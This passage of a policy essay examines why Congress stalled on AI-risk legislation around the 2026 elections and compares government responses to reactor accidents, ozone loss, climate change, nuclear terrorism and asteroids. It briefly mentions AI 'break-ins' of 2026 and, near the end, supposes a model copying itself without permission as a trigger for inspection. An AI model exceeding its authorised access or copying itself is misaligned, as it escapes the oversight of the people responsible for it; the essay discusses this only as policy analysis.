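The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. They won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Members of Congress disagreed about which committee should handle AI. Hickenlooper asked both candidates for Senate majority leader to create a select committee on AI, and Van Hollen, one of the two, wanted a joint committee of both chambers. Some incoming committee heads lobbied against a select panel in the House because it would take work away from them. Cruz, who was about to lose his chairmanship, said that moving AI out of the existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. On 1 December, Senate Democrats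 re-elected Schumer over Van Hollen. Schumer had promised to make AI a top priority but had not taken a position on the select committee.

Several members acted without waiting for a new committee. More than two dozen House members joined a new AI safety caucus, which plans to assess incidents quickly and advise Congress on them. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws and require audits when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte, her Republican partner, had not agreed to the changes. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Maria Cantwell, who was likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. House Democrats had already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours.

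At April's roundtable, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, asked about the war with Iran, energy use and the climate. After the election, she wanted Democrats to put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of their agenda "on day 1". Hakeem Jeffries, who was due to become speaker, had promised in September to make AI a priority. But in November, *Jeffries Chosen To Lead US House Dems* (Figueroa and Miranda) listed his main aims as lowering health costs, changing immigration policy and reining in the war with Iran.

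Even if all 56 Democrats in the Senate agreed on a bill, they would usually need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to pass it. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 House members besides the 259 Democrats. Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, so a narrow law may be possible. A ban on superintelligence almost certainly won't become law while Trump is president. He told the United Nations in September that his government would "encourage it, not rein it in".

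### Why attention rose and the bills stalled

The rush of statements from members began the day after Coxon's post, which suggests that the post prompted it. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack in July had not led to a comparable rush, although Congress was away for much of the time between the disclosure and the post. Hinton and others had given probabilities like Hubinger's for years, so the number alone does not explain the response well.

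But many of the proposals predated the post. Sanders had announced his ban, Thune and Klobuchar were already writing their bill, and Lieu had discussed a select committee with Jeffries the week before. Coxon may have drawn attention to these members' views more than he changed them. The incidents had probably made his warning easier to believe, the election gave politicians a reason to be seen responding, and Amodei's essay kept the subject in the news. On 3 September, OpenAI had also begun releasing a model that its president said might count as artificial general intelligence. Because all of this happened within a few weeks, nobody can separate the effect of the warning from the effects of the incidents and the election.

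Researchers could narrow the possibilities by counting each member's daily public statements about AI from June onwards. A rise in late July would suggest that the incidents prompted members to speak, while one that began on 9 September would suggest the warning did. If members in close races reacted more strongly than members in safe seats, the election probably mattered too. Even then, researchers could not tell from the count whether Coxon would have had the same effect in a year without the break-ins.

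Lack of time, the simplest explanation for the stall, can't be the only one. On 9 November, after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill introduced in September, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would speed up federal permits and protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. The Senate could therefore find time for an AI-related bill once enough members agreed on it.

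Disagreement seems to have mattered more. The negotiators said they had no deal, and other members were divided over state laws, which agency should be in charge, and whether to ban superintelligence or test for it. Many Democrats were also talking in September about acting in 2027. They had less reason to compromise on a bill if they expected to control Congress a few months later, although none of them gave this as a reason for the stall. Republican leaders were being asked to pass a law that the president of their own party opposed.

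Congress had also stalled on AI legislation under a president who wanted it. In 2023, when Democrats held the Senate and the White House, Schumer organised nine private forums on AI. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) recalls that bills on deceptive election material, high-risk systems and privacy then failed despite support from both parties. They partly blame the private forums for keeping the public from learning why the bills were needed, while Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Trump's opposition and the nearness of an election can't explain that failure.

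The new Congress will have more time and different leaders, but it will face the same president and many of the same disputes. If the Senate negotiators reach a deal within a few months, lack of time was probably a large part of the problem in September. If they fail again, the disagreements over state laws and federal powers will seem a better explanation.

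## How governments treated five other catastrophic risks

Experts warned governments about unprecedented disasters long before they warned Congress about AI. Since the 1950s, governments have had to decide what to do about reactor meltdowns, damage to the ozone layer, climate change, nuclear terrorism and asteroid impacts. They spent enormous sums on some of these dangers and very little on others, and probability alone does not explain the difference. The number of steps in each argument, who vouched for it, what people had observed before governments acted, and what acting cost also help explain it.

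### Reactor accidents

Early reactor designers mostly did not use probabilities. They listed the failures they considered credible, such as a burst pipe or a loss of power, and designed plants to survive them. *WASH-1400* (Bartel 2016), a history published by the US nuclear regulator, describes a series of failed attempts to use probabilities instead. In 1953, the head of statistics at the Hanford weapons reactors proposed treating a disaster as a "chain of events", judging each link and combining the results. His employer, General Electric, lacked suitable data and could not identify every path to failure.

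In 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published alarming estimates of the damage a major accident could do. Some of the experts it consulted refused to say how likely such an accident was, because giving a figure would imply that somebody could know. In the 1960s, a contractor's estimates of the likelihood ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion a year.

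In 1970, Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see an unpublished update, in which the damage was even worse. The AEC refused and promised a new study. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, which took about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen was counting on more powerful computers and a growing body of operating data. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over as regulator in January 1975, published the results that year as the *Reactor Safety Study*, better known as WASH-1400.

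The study relied on event trees, which start with one failure and branch each time a safety system either works or fails. In the study's simplified example, a large pipe bursts, and the outcome depends on whether the plant has electricity, emergency cooling starts, sprays and filters clean the air, and the containment building holds. These four yes-or-no questions give 16 paths. But the other systems need electricity, so the analysts could cross out the branches that follow a power failure, which removes about half of the paths. To get the probability of a path, they multiplied the probability of a burst pipe by the probability of each branch on that path.

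These are conditional probabilities, like Carlsmith's. The analysts let a system's chance of failing differ between paths, and warned that treating all failures as independent could cause serious errors. For example, suppose two pumps each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail one time in a million. If a tenth of the failures come from a maintenance mistake that disables both pumps, both will fail about one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

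Many of these systems had never failed in service, so there were no failure records. The analysts therefore drew fault trees, which work backwards from a failure through its causes until they reach parts, such as valves, whose failures had been recorded. Safety equipment loses power if either its alternating or its direct current fails, so if each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing power is about 2 in 1,000. Alternating current is lost only if the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail, so the analysts multiplied those probabilities.

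The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. For the 100 reactors expected by about 1980, that meant a chance of 1 in 200 each year, which was higher than many specialists had assumed. The later steps of the analysis were more reassuring, because only about one melt in 5,000 would quickly kill 1,000 people or more. The chance of such an accident was 1 in 100 million per reactor per year, or one in a million a year for 100 reactors. The executive summary gave the same chance for a meteor killing 1,000 people in an American population centre.

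That comparison counted only people who would die soon after the accident, because comparable figures for delayed deaths from fires or storms did not exist. Another table in the summary listed 170 extra cancers a year from a one-in-a-million accident, mostly over a few decades, which adds up to thousands of cases. Operating experience was also too short to confirm the estimate. American reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. The chance of a meltdown in that time was only 1% if the estimate was right, and still only about 10% if the true risk was ten times higher.

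Politicians and journalists repeated the comparisons. In 1974, the AEC's head, Dixy Lee Ray, told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind twice at poker. Critics replied that poker odds are known exactly, while the odds of a major accident were not. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television broadcast *Nuclear Reactors* presented the comparison with a meteor as the study's major finding. Few viewers would have learned that the estimate depended on thousands of branching sequences of events, let alone which ones were doubtful.

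### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

In 1977, Morris Udall, who chaired the responsible House committee, complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. He asked for a new summary by independent authors, but the NRC offered a technical review instead. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty, but could not say by how much.

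Some of the flaws they found made reactors look too safe. The analysts had dealt poorly with failures that share a cause, and the reviewers did not believe the analysts' claim that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. Other flaws pushed the estimate up, such as giving operators no credit for improvising in an emergency. The reviewers also pointed out that nobody can prove a tree includes every path. They still called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One of the seven, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already shown.

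On 18 January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said that it did not regard the overall estimate of risk as reliable. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent the statement to Congress the same day. The commission also supported wider use of the method, according to the copy that an NRC lawyer, Lewis (1979) (not the physicist who led the review), sent to a licensing appeal board. In *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, Chilk (1979) told staff to attach the critical review whenever they distributed the summary in future. The *New York Times* headline was "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study", so someone who read only the headline would have thought the whole approach was discredited. In its own later history, the NRC conceded that the summary had sounded far more certain than the data allowed.

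Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Pumps failed, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators misled by their instruments shut off pumps that the reactor needed. WASH-1400 had not described that sequence and had analysed a different design. But it had concluded that small leaks and human error mattered more than people thought, and that large pipe breaks mattered less. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months earlier that the NRC's priorities did not reflect these findings. The containment building held, as WASH-1400 had predicted, and the public received no significant dose of radiation.

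By the study's estimate, the chance of a core melt at any of 100 reactors within three and a half years of publication was under 2%, and fewer than 100 were running. The accident happened within that time, which suggests that the estimate was too low, although a single event can't settle the matter, just as Trump's nomination could not show that 2% had been a bad forecast.

Three Mile Island therefore did more to revive the method than to confirm the original probabilities. Bartel recounts that researchers began studying human error, fires and earthquakes in detail, and that the industry adopted the method for its own purposes. A 1990 study with 15 more years of data obtained similar results and found plants somewhat safer. In 1995, the NRC said that it should use the method in all regulatory matters where the data allowed, alongside the older approach of designing plants to withstand a list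 of specified accidents. Budnitz, one of the reviewers, later judged the frequencies in WASH-1400 "more or less right", but he had also run the NRC's research office. In 2011, a tsunami, the sort of shared cause that had worried the critics, knocked out the emergency power at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

Regulators did not always act quickly after a study identified a weakness. WASH-1400 identified a total loss of power as an important danger in 1975, and the NRC issued a rule about it 13 years later, in 1988.

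### Ozone loss

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once standard in refrigerators, foams and electronics factories. They drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, and that light causes skin cancer. The International Institute for Sustainable Development also lists cataracts and damage to the food chain among the harms (IISD, 2021). The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed the first steps in this chain in 1974.

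People had observed very little of this chain when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Richard Benedick (2005), who had led the American negotiators, told the Senate that computer models predicted no global ozone loss for at least 20 years at existing emission levels. The available readings showed a decrease in ultraviolet light at the ground. Scientists had reported a seasonal ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, but it did not fit the models, and most of them thought it was an anomaly, possibly with natural causes.

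IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* attributes more influence to the discovery of the ozone hole, saying it spurred governments to move from the Vienna Convention of 1985, which contained no controls, to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Both accounts can be true, since a frightening observation can make politicians act faster before anyone has explained it.

How long the treaty preceded proof depends on what counts as proof. An Antarctic expedition that ended in October 1987 identified chlorine chemicals as the main cause of the ozone depletion, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Benedick dates the "smoking gun" to March 1988. Physics Today's *Ozone Depletion at the Poles* (1988) reported that the expedition's full data, which scientists presented that May, left no doubt. Yet The Moscow Times' *CFCs Confirmed As Ozone Killer* reports that NASA scientists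 announced the "first conclusive evidence" from a satellite that was not launched until the 1990s.

Governments agreed to cut CFCs by roughly half about six months before there was proof of what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The restrictions began after that proof, when the treaty took effect in January 1989. The treaty included a procedure for changing the size of the cut, which governments soon used. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, in which more than 100 scientists re-examined measurements for NASA, two United Nations bodies and other agencies, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7% to 3%. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that by September the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted a complete phase-out. An amendment agreed in London then set 2000 as the deadline for ending CFC production, according to the WMO,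 the UN's weather agency.

Voters do not seem to have demanded this. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* cites an American poll from the winter after the signing in which ozone ranked 14th of 28 environmental problems. Fewer than half of respondents were seriously concerned about it.

Cost is a better explanation. CFCs had powerful defenders. In March 1988 the chairman of DuPont, a leading manufacturer, refused to stop making them, but the company reversed itself three weeks later. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on substitutes had been making regulation easier since long before the treaty. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites EPA estimates that action would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $1 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths,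 even if no other country joined. An American official who thought the chemistry had only a one-in-ten chance of being right could still have justified signing, because the expected benefit would have been more than $100 billion.

### Climate change

Climate science rested on more measurements when governments met in Paris in 2015 than ozone science did in 1987. Sean Davis, a US government climate scientist, told The Conversation (2018) that the risks of CFCs were less certain when countries signed the Montreal Protocol than the risks of greenhouse gases were in 2018. Governments had accepted the basic argument about climate risk in 1992, when they agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. Five years later, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries from new limits.

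In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether people who agree on a danger might still fail to prevent it because they don't know how much action is needed. Groups of ten played a game for money. Each player could keep their money or put some into a common pool, and everyone lost a large sum if the pool fell short of a threshold. Groups that knew the threshold usually reached it, even when they did not know exactly how much they stood to lose. When players knew only that the threshold lay somewhere in a wide range, cooperation collapsed.

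A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Ten countries can cut emissions at a cost of $1 billion a unit, and each will lose $20 billion if their total cuts fall below a threshold. Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150 units, and nine countries have cut 15 each. The tenth can avoid the $20 billion loss by spending $15 billion to cut the last 15 units. Cutting only 14 would not prevent the loss, so it is better off cutting all 15.

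Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each extra unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth $2 billion to the ten countries together but only $0.2 billion to the country that pays $1 billion for the unit, so every country can fully accept the science and still stop paying.

In a follow-up, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty About Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range in which the threshold might lie. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide. More research may therefore change little until it locates the threshold quite precisely. Proving that the catastrophe would be worse than people thought might not help at all.

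The players in the experiments were equals with small sums at stake. Real countries differ in wealth and vulnerability, and they can use trade to put pressure on each other. Much of the damage from warming also builds up gradually, so every avoided tonne of emissions does some good whether or not there is a threshold. The experiments still show that inaction can occur without doubt about the science.

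They also leave out conflicts within countries, where coal miners and oil companies can easily foresee their losses. Sunstein compared the ozone treaty with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, using an estimate that Kyoto would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. Economists who gave more weight to later generations or counted people abroad would reach a different figure. But the gap between costs and benefits helps explain why the United States ratified the ozone treaty unanimously and rejected Kyoto.

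### Nuclear terrorism and the one percent doctrine

In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind described how Vice President Dick Cheney responded, at a White House meeting in November 2001, to news that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to "treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". Suskind argued that this way of thinking shaped much of what the administration did next, including the case for invading Iraq. His account relies heavily on interviews with officials, some unnamed.

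A terrorist nuclear attack also depends on several steps. The attackers need expertise, enough uranium or plutonium, a working device and a way to get it to a city. Under Cheney's rule, officials were to treat a 1% chance as a certainty, so they didn't need to estimate the likelihood of each step. This gave the risk a hundred times its proper weight, whereas students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments gave a 1% chance of a loss about four times its proper weight.

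A policy that removed a 1% chance of a $1 trillion attack would be worth up to $10 billion, but an official who treats the attack as certain could justify spending the full $1 trillion to prevent it. The doctrine also gives officials no way to choose between dangers. If invading a country has a 1% chance of helping terrorists obtain a weapon, officials must treat that as certain too, so they would have to both invade and not invade. Sunstein made a similar objection in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), comparing the doctrine with strict versions of the precautionary principle, which some environmentalists use to oppose new technologies. Precautions carry their own risks, which officials miss if they consider only one danger.

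A more defensible version of the argument is that even a 1% chance of a nuclear attack on a city easily justifies questioning the scientists and pressing Pakistan to act. The probability was also a guess about people who were trying to hide, so waiting for a better estimate could have been fatal. This reasoning supports small, reversible steps that gather information, but it gives little support to a war. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

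In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), John Mueller and Mark Stewart calculated that the United States had raised its domestic security spending by more than $1 trillion in the decade after September 2001. They estimated that, to be justified, the extra spending would have to stop more than four attacks a day on the scale of the failed 2010 car bomb in Times Square. The result depends on the size of the attack, since preventing one nuclear explosion would be worth far more than stopping many car bombs. Officials seldom published such comparisons, and after nearly 3,000 deaths on September 11, few voters asked for them.

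### Asteroids

In July 1994, as fragments of a comet were striking Jupiter, a House committee asked NASA to plan a survey of comets and asteroids wider than one kilometre that could hit Earth. Asteroids that size could cause a global disaster, and NASA later set itself the goal of finding 90% of them, which it reached around 2010. In 2005, Congress required NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020. NASA had found fewer than half by then, and despite the mandate it had not received enough money for the telescopes.

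The argument for the survey had few steps: an asteroid exists, its orbit crosses Earth's, and it either hits or misses. Astronomers publish their observations, so specialists in other countries can check the calculations. The remedy was also cheap. NASA's annual spending grew from a few million dollars to more than $100 million, and in 2022 the agency showed it could change an asteroid's path by crashing a spacecraft into it.

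The system was used for the asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile discovered on 27 December 2024. The asteroid was roughly 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city but not to threaten civilisation, and it had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. In late January 2025 the estimated chance of impact passed 1%, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, had already agreed to issue a formal notice. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and had fallen to 0.004% six days later.

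Anyone following the news in early February would have seen the danger growing, but such a rise is normal for an asteroid that will miss. Early observations leave a wide range of places where the object might be on the day. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres across. If the range is 1.27 million kilometres wide and every position in it is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1%. Better observations might shrink the range to 410,000 kilometres with Earth still inside, which raises the chance to 3.1%. When the next observations leave Earth outside the range, the chance drops almost to zero. (Real calculations don't treat every position as equally likely, but the pattern is the same.)

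The warning network and Cheney's doctrine thus called for very different responses to a 1% chance. Astronomers responded with a public notice and more telescope time, but did not build a spacecraft to deflect an object that would probably miss. They could wait because they had nearly eight years and knew that each observation would improve the estimate.

### Six explanations for the different responses

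The table sets out the five cases.

| Risk | Steps in the argument | Who vouched for it | Observed before major action | Cost and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor accidents | Thousands of sequences, each with several failures | The AEC, then the NRC | Safety equipment failing, but no core melt in US commercial water-cooled reactors by 1975 | Owners paid for upgrades; rules tightened over decades |
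| Ozone loss | About five | NASA, UN agencies and university chemists | An unexplained hole over Antarctica | About $21 billion in the United States; near-complete phase-out |
| Climate change | A few in physics, then many about damage and policy | National academies and the IPCC | Rising temperatures | Hundreds of billions of dollars; treaties with weak enforcement |
| Nuclear terrorism | About four | Intelligence agencies, mostly in secret | The attacks of September 2001 and a meeting with scientists | Over $1 trillion on all domestic security in a decade, besides wars |
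| Asteroids | Two or three | NASA and other space agencies, with public data | Craters and a comet hitting Jupiter | Up to a few hundred million dollars a year; surveys and one deflection test |

Arguments with fewer steps are easier to follow, but the number of steps did not determine how much governments spent. The asteroid argument is the shortest, yet governments spent the least on that risk. The next table lists six other possible explanations, with a rough judgement of where each applies, and includes AI for comparison.

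| Risk | Measurable | Clear precedent | Identifiable enemy | Cheap remedy | Trusted institutions | Concentrated losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor accidents | Partly | Not in US commercial water-cooled reactors before 1979 | No | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Ozone loss | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with substitutes to sell |
| Climate change | Largely | Partly | No | No | Yes, but disputed by party | Yes |
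| Nuclear terrorism | No | Of terrorism, not of a nuclear attack | Yes | No | Partly | Few |
| Asteroids | Yes | Yes, mostly ancient | No | Yes | Yes | Almost none |
| Advanced AI | No | No | Only on some routes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |

How easily a risk can be measured explains little about the size of the response. The United States spent the most on terrorism, the risk it could measure least. Warming, for example, is much easier to measure than a terrorist group's intentions. Being able to measure a risk may still make the response more proportionate. Astronomers raised and lowered their concern as the data changed, but nobody could say what evidence would have brought Cheney's 1% down to zero.

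Precedent helps explain why Americans accepted such large spending after September 2001, and why rules on reactor operators changed after Three Mile Island. But governments restricted CFCs before anyone could show that thinner ozone had caused extra skin cancer. Of the five risks, only terrorism had an identifiable enemy, which can explain why the response to it was so large but not why the response to ozone depletion was more successful than the response to climate change. Trust in institutions can't explain that difference either, because many of the same agencies vouched for the science on both.

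Governments acted more readily when the remedy was cheap and no industry stood to lose much. CFC makers could sell substitutes, whereas coal companies mostly could not, and hardly anyone loses money when NASA looks for asteroids. Governments spent huge sums on counterterrorism, but the cost was spread over all taxpayers, while security firms and agencies gained. Who pays may therefore matter more than how much. This is uncertain, because fear of another attack could have overcome organised opposition had there been any.

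### What AI risk has in common with each case

Like WASH-1400, Carlsmith's argument multiplies conditional probabilities to estimate the risk of a disaster nobody has seen. Its estimates have weaker support, because the reactor analysts had failure records for valves and pumps, and no such records exist for companies keeping control of superintelligent systems. The AI break-ins of 2026, like the Three Mile Island accident, were limited failures of a general kind that analysts had warned about, and they provide little evidence about the probability of the worst outcome.

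AI resembles the ozone problem in having few producers and a possible harm that governments would have to prevent before seeing it. Independent audits might be cheap, as switching from CFCs turned out to be, but a pause would be expensive because frontier developers have no harmless substitute to sell.

The climate experiments apply to AI if systems become dangerous at some level of capability and nobody knows what that level is. Each country or company could then gain by building slightly more capable systems while sharing the added risk with everyone else. A test that located the dangerous level would make cooperation easier, but the experiments suggest that an imprecise test might not. The comparison fails if a developer believes its own next system would cause a catastrophe, because it would then have a selfish reason to stop.

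As with terrorism, nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the people or systems behind it may adapt to whatever defences governments build. Policymakers could also repeat a mistake made about terrorism by treating a small chance of extinction as a certainty and ignoring the harm the remedy might do. Some opponents of regulation make that mistake about China when they treat losing the AI race as the only danger that counts.

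Policymakers could prepare for AI risks as they do for asteroids, by deciding in advance which findings trigger which responses. For example, a model that copies itself without permission might trigger an outside inspection. But they have no measurements of AI risk comparable to those of an asteroid's orbit. More data on an orbit will show whether the asteroid will hit, whereas another year of AI research may leave experts disagreeing as much as before.

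These comparisons can't show which feature matters most, because six features that are each either present or absent can combine in 64 ways, and five cases cover at most five of them. Most of the evidence also comes from one country, and anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each case turned out, which makes it easier to call a remedy cheap if it worked. Choosing different cases could change the ranking. For example, in 1976 the US government acted quickly on a short argument from trusted experts and vaccinated about 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and the episode is mostly remembered as a mistake.
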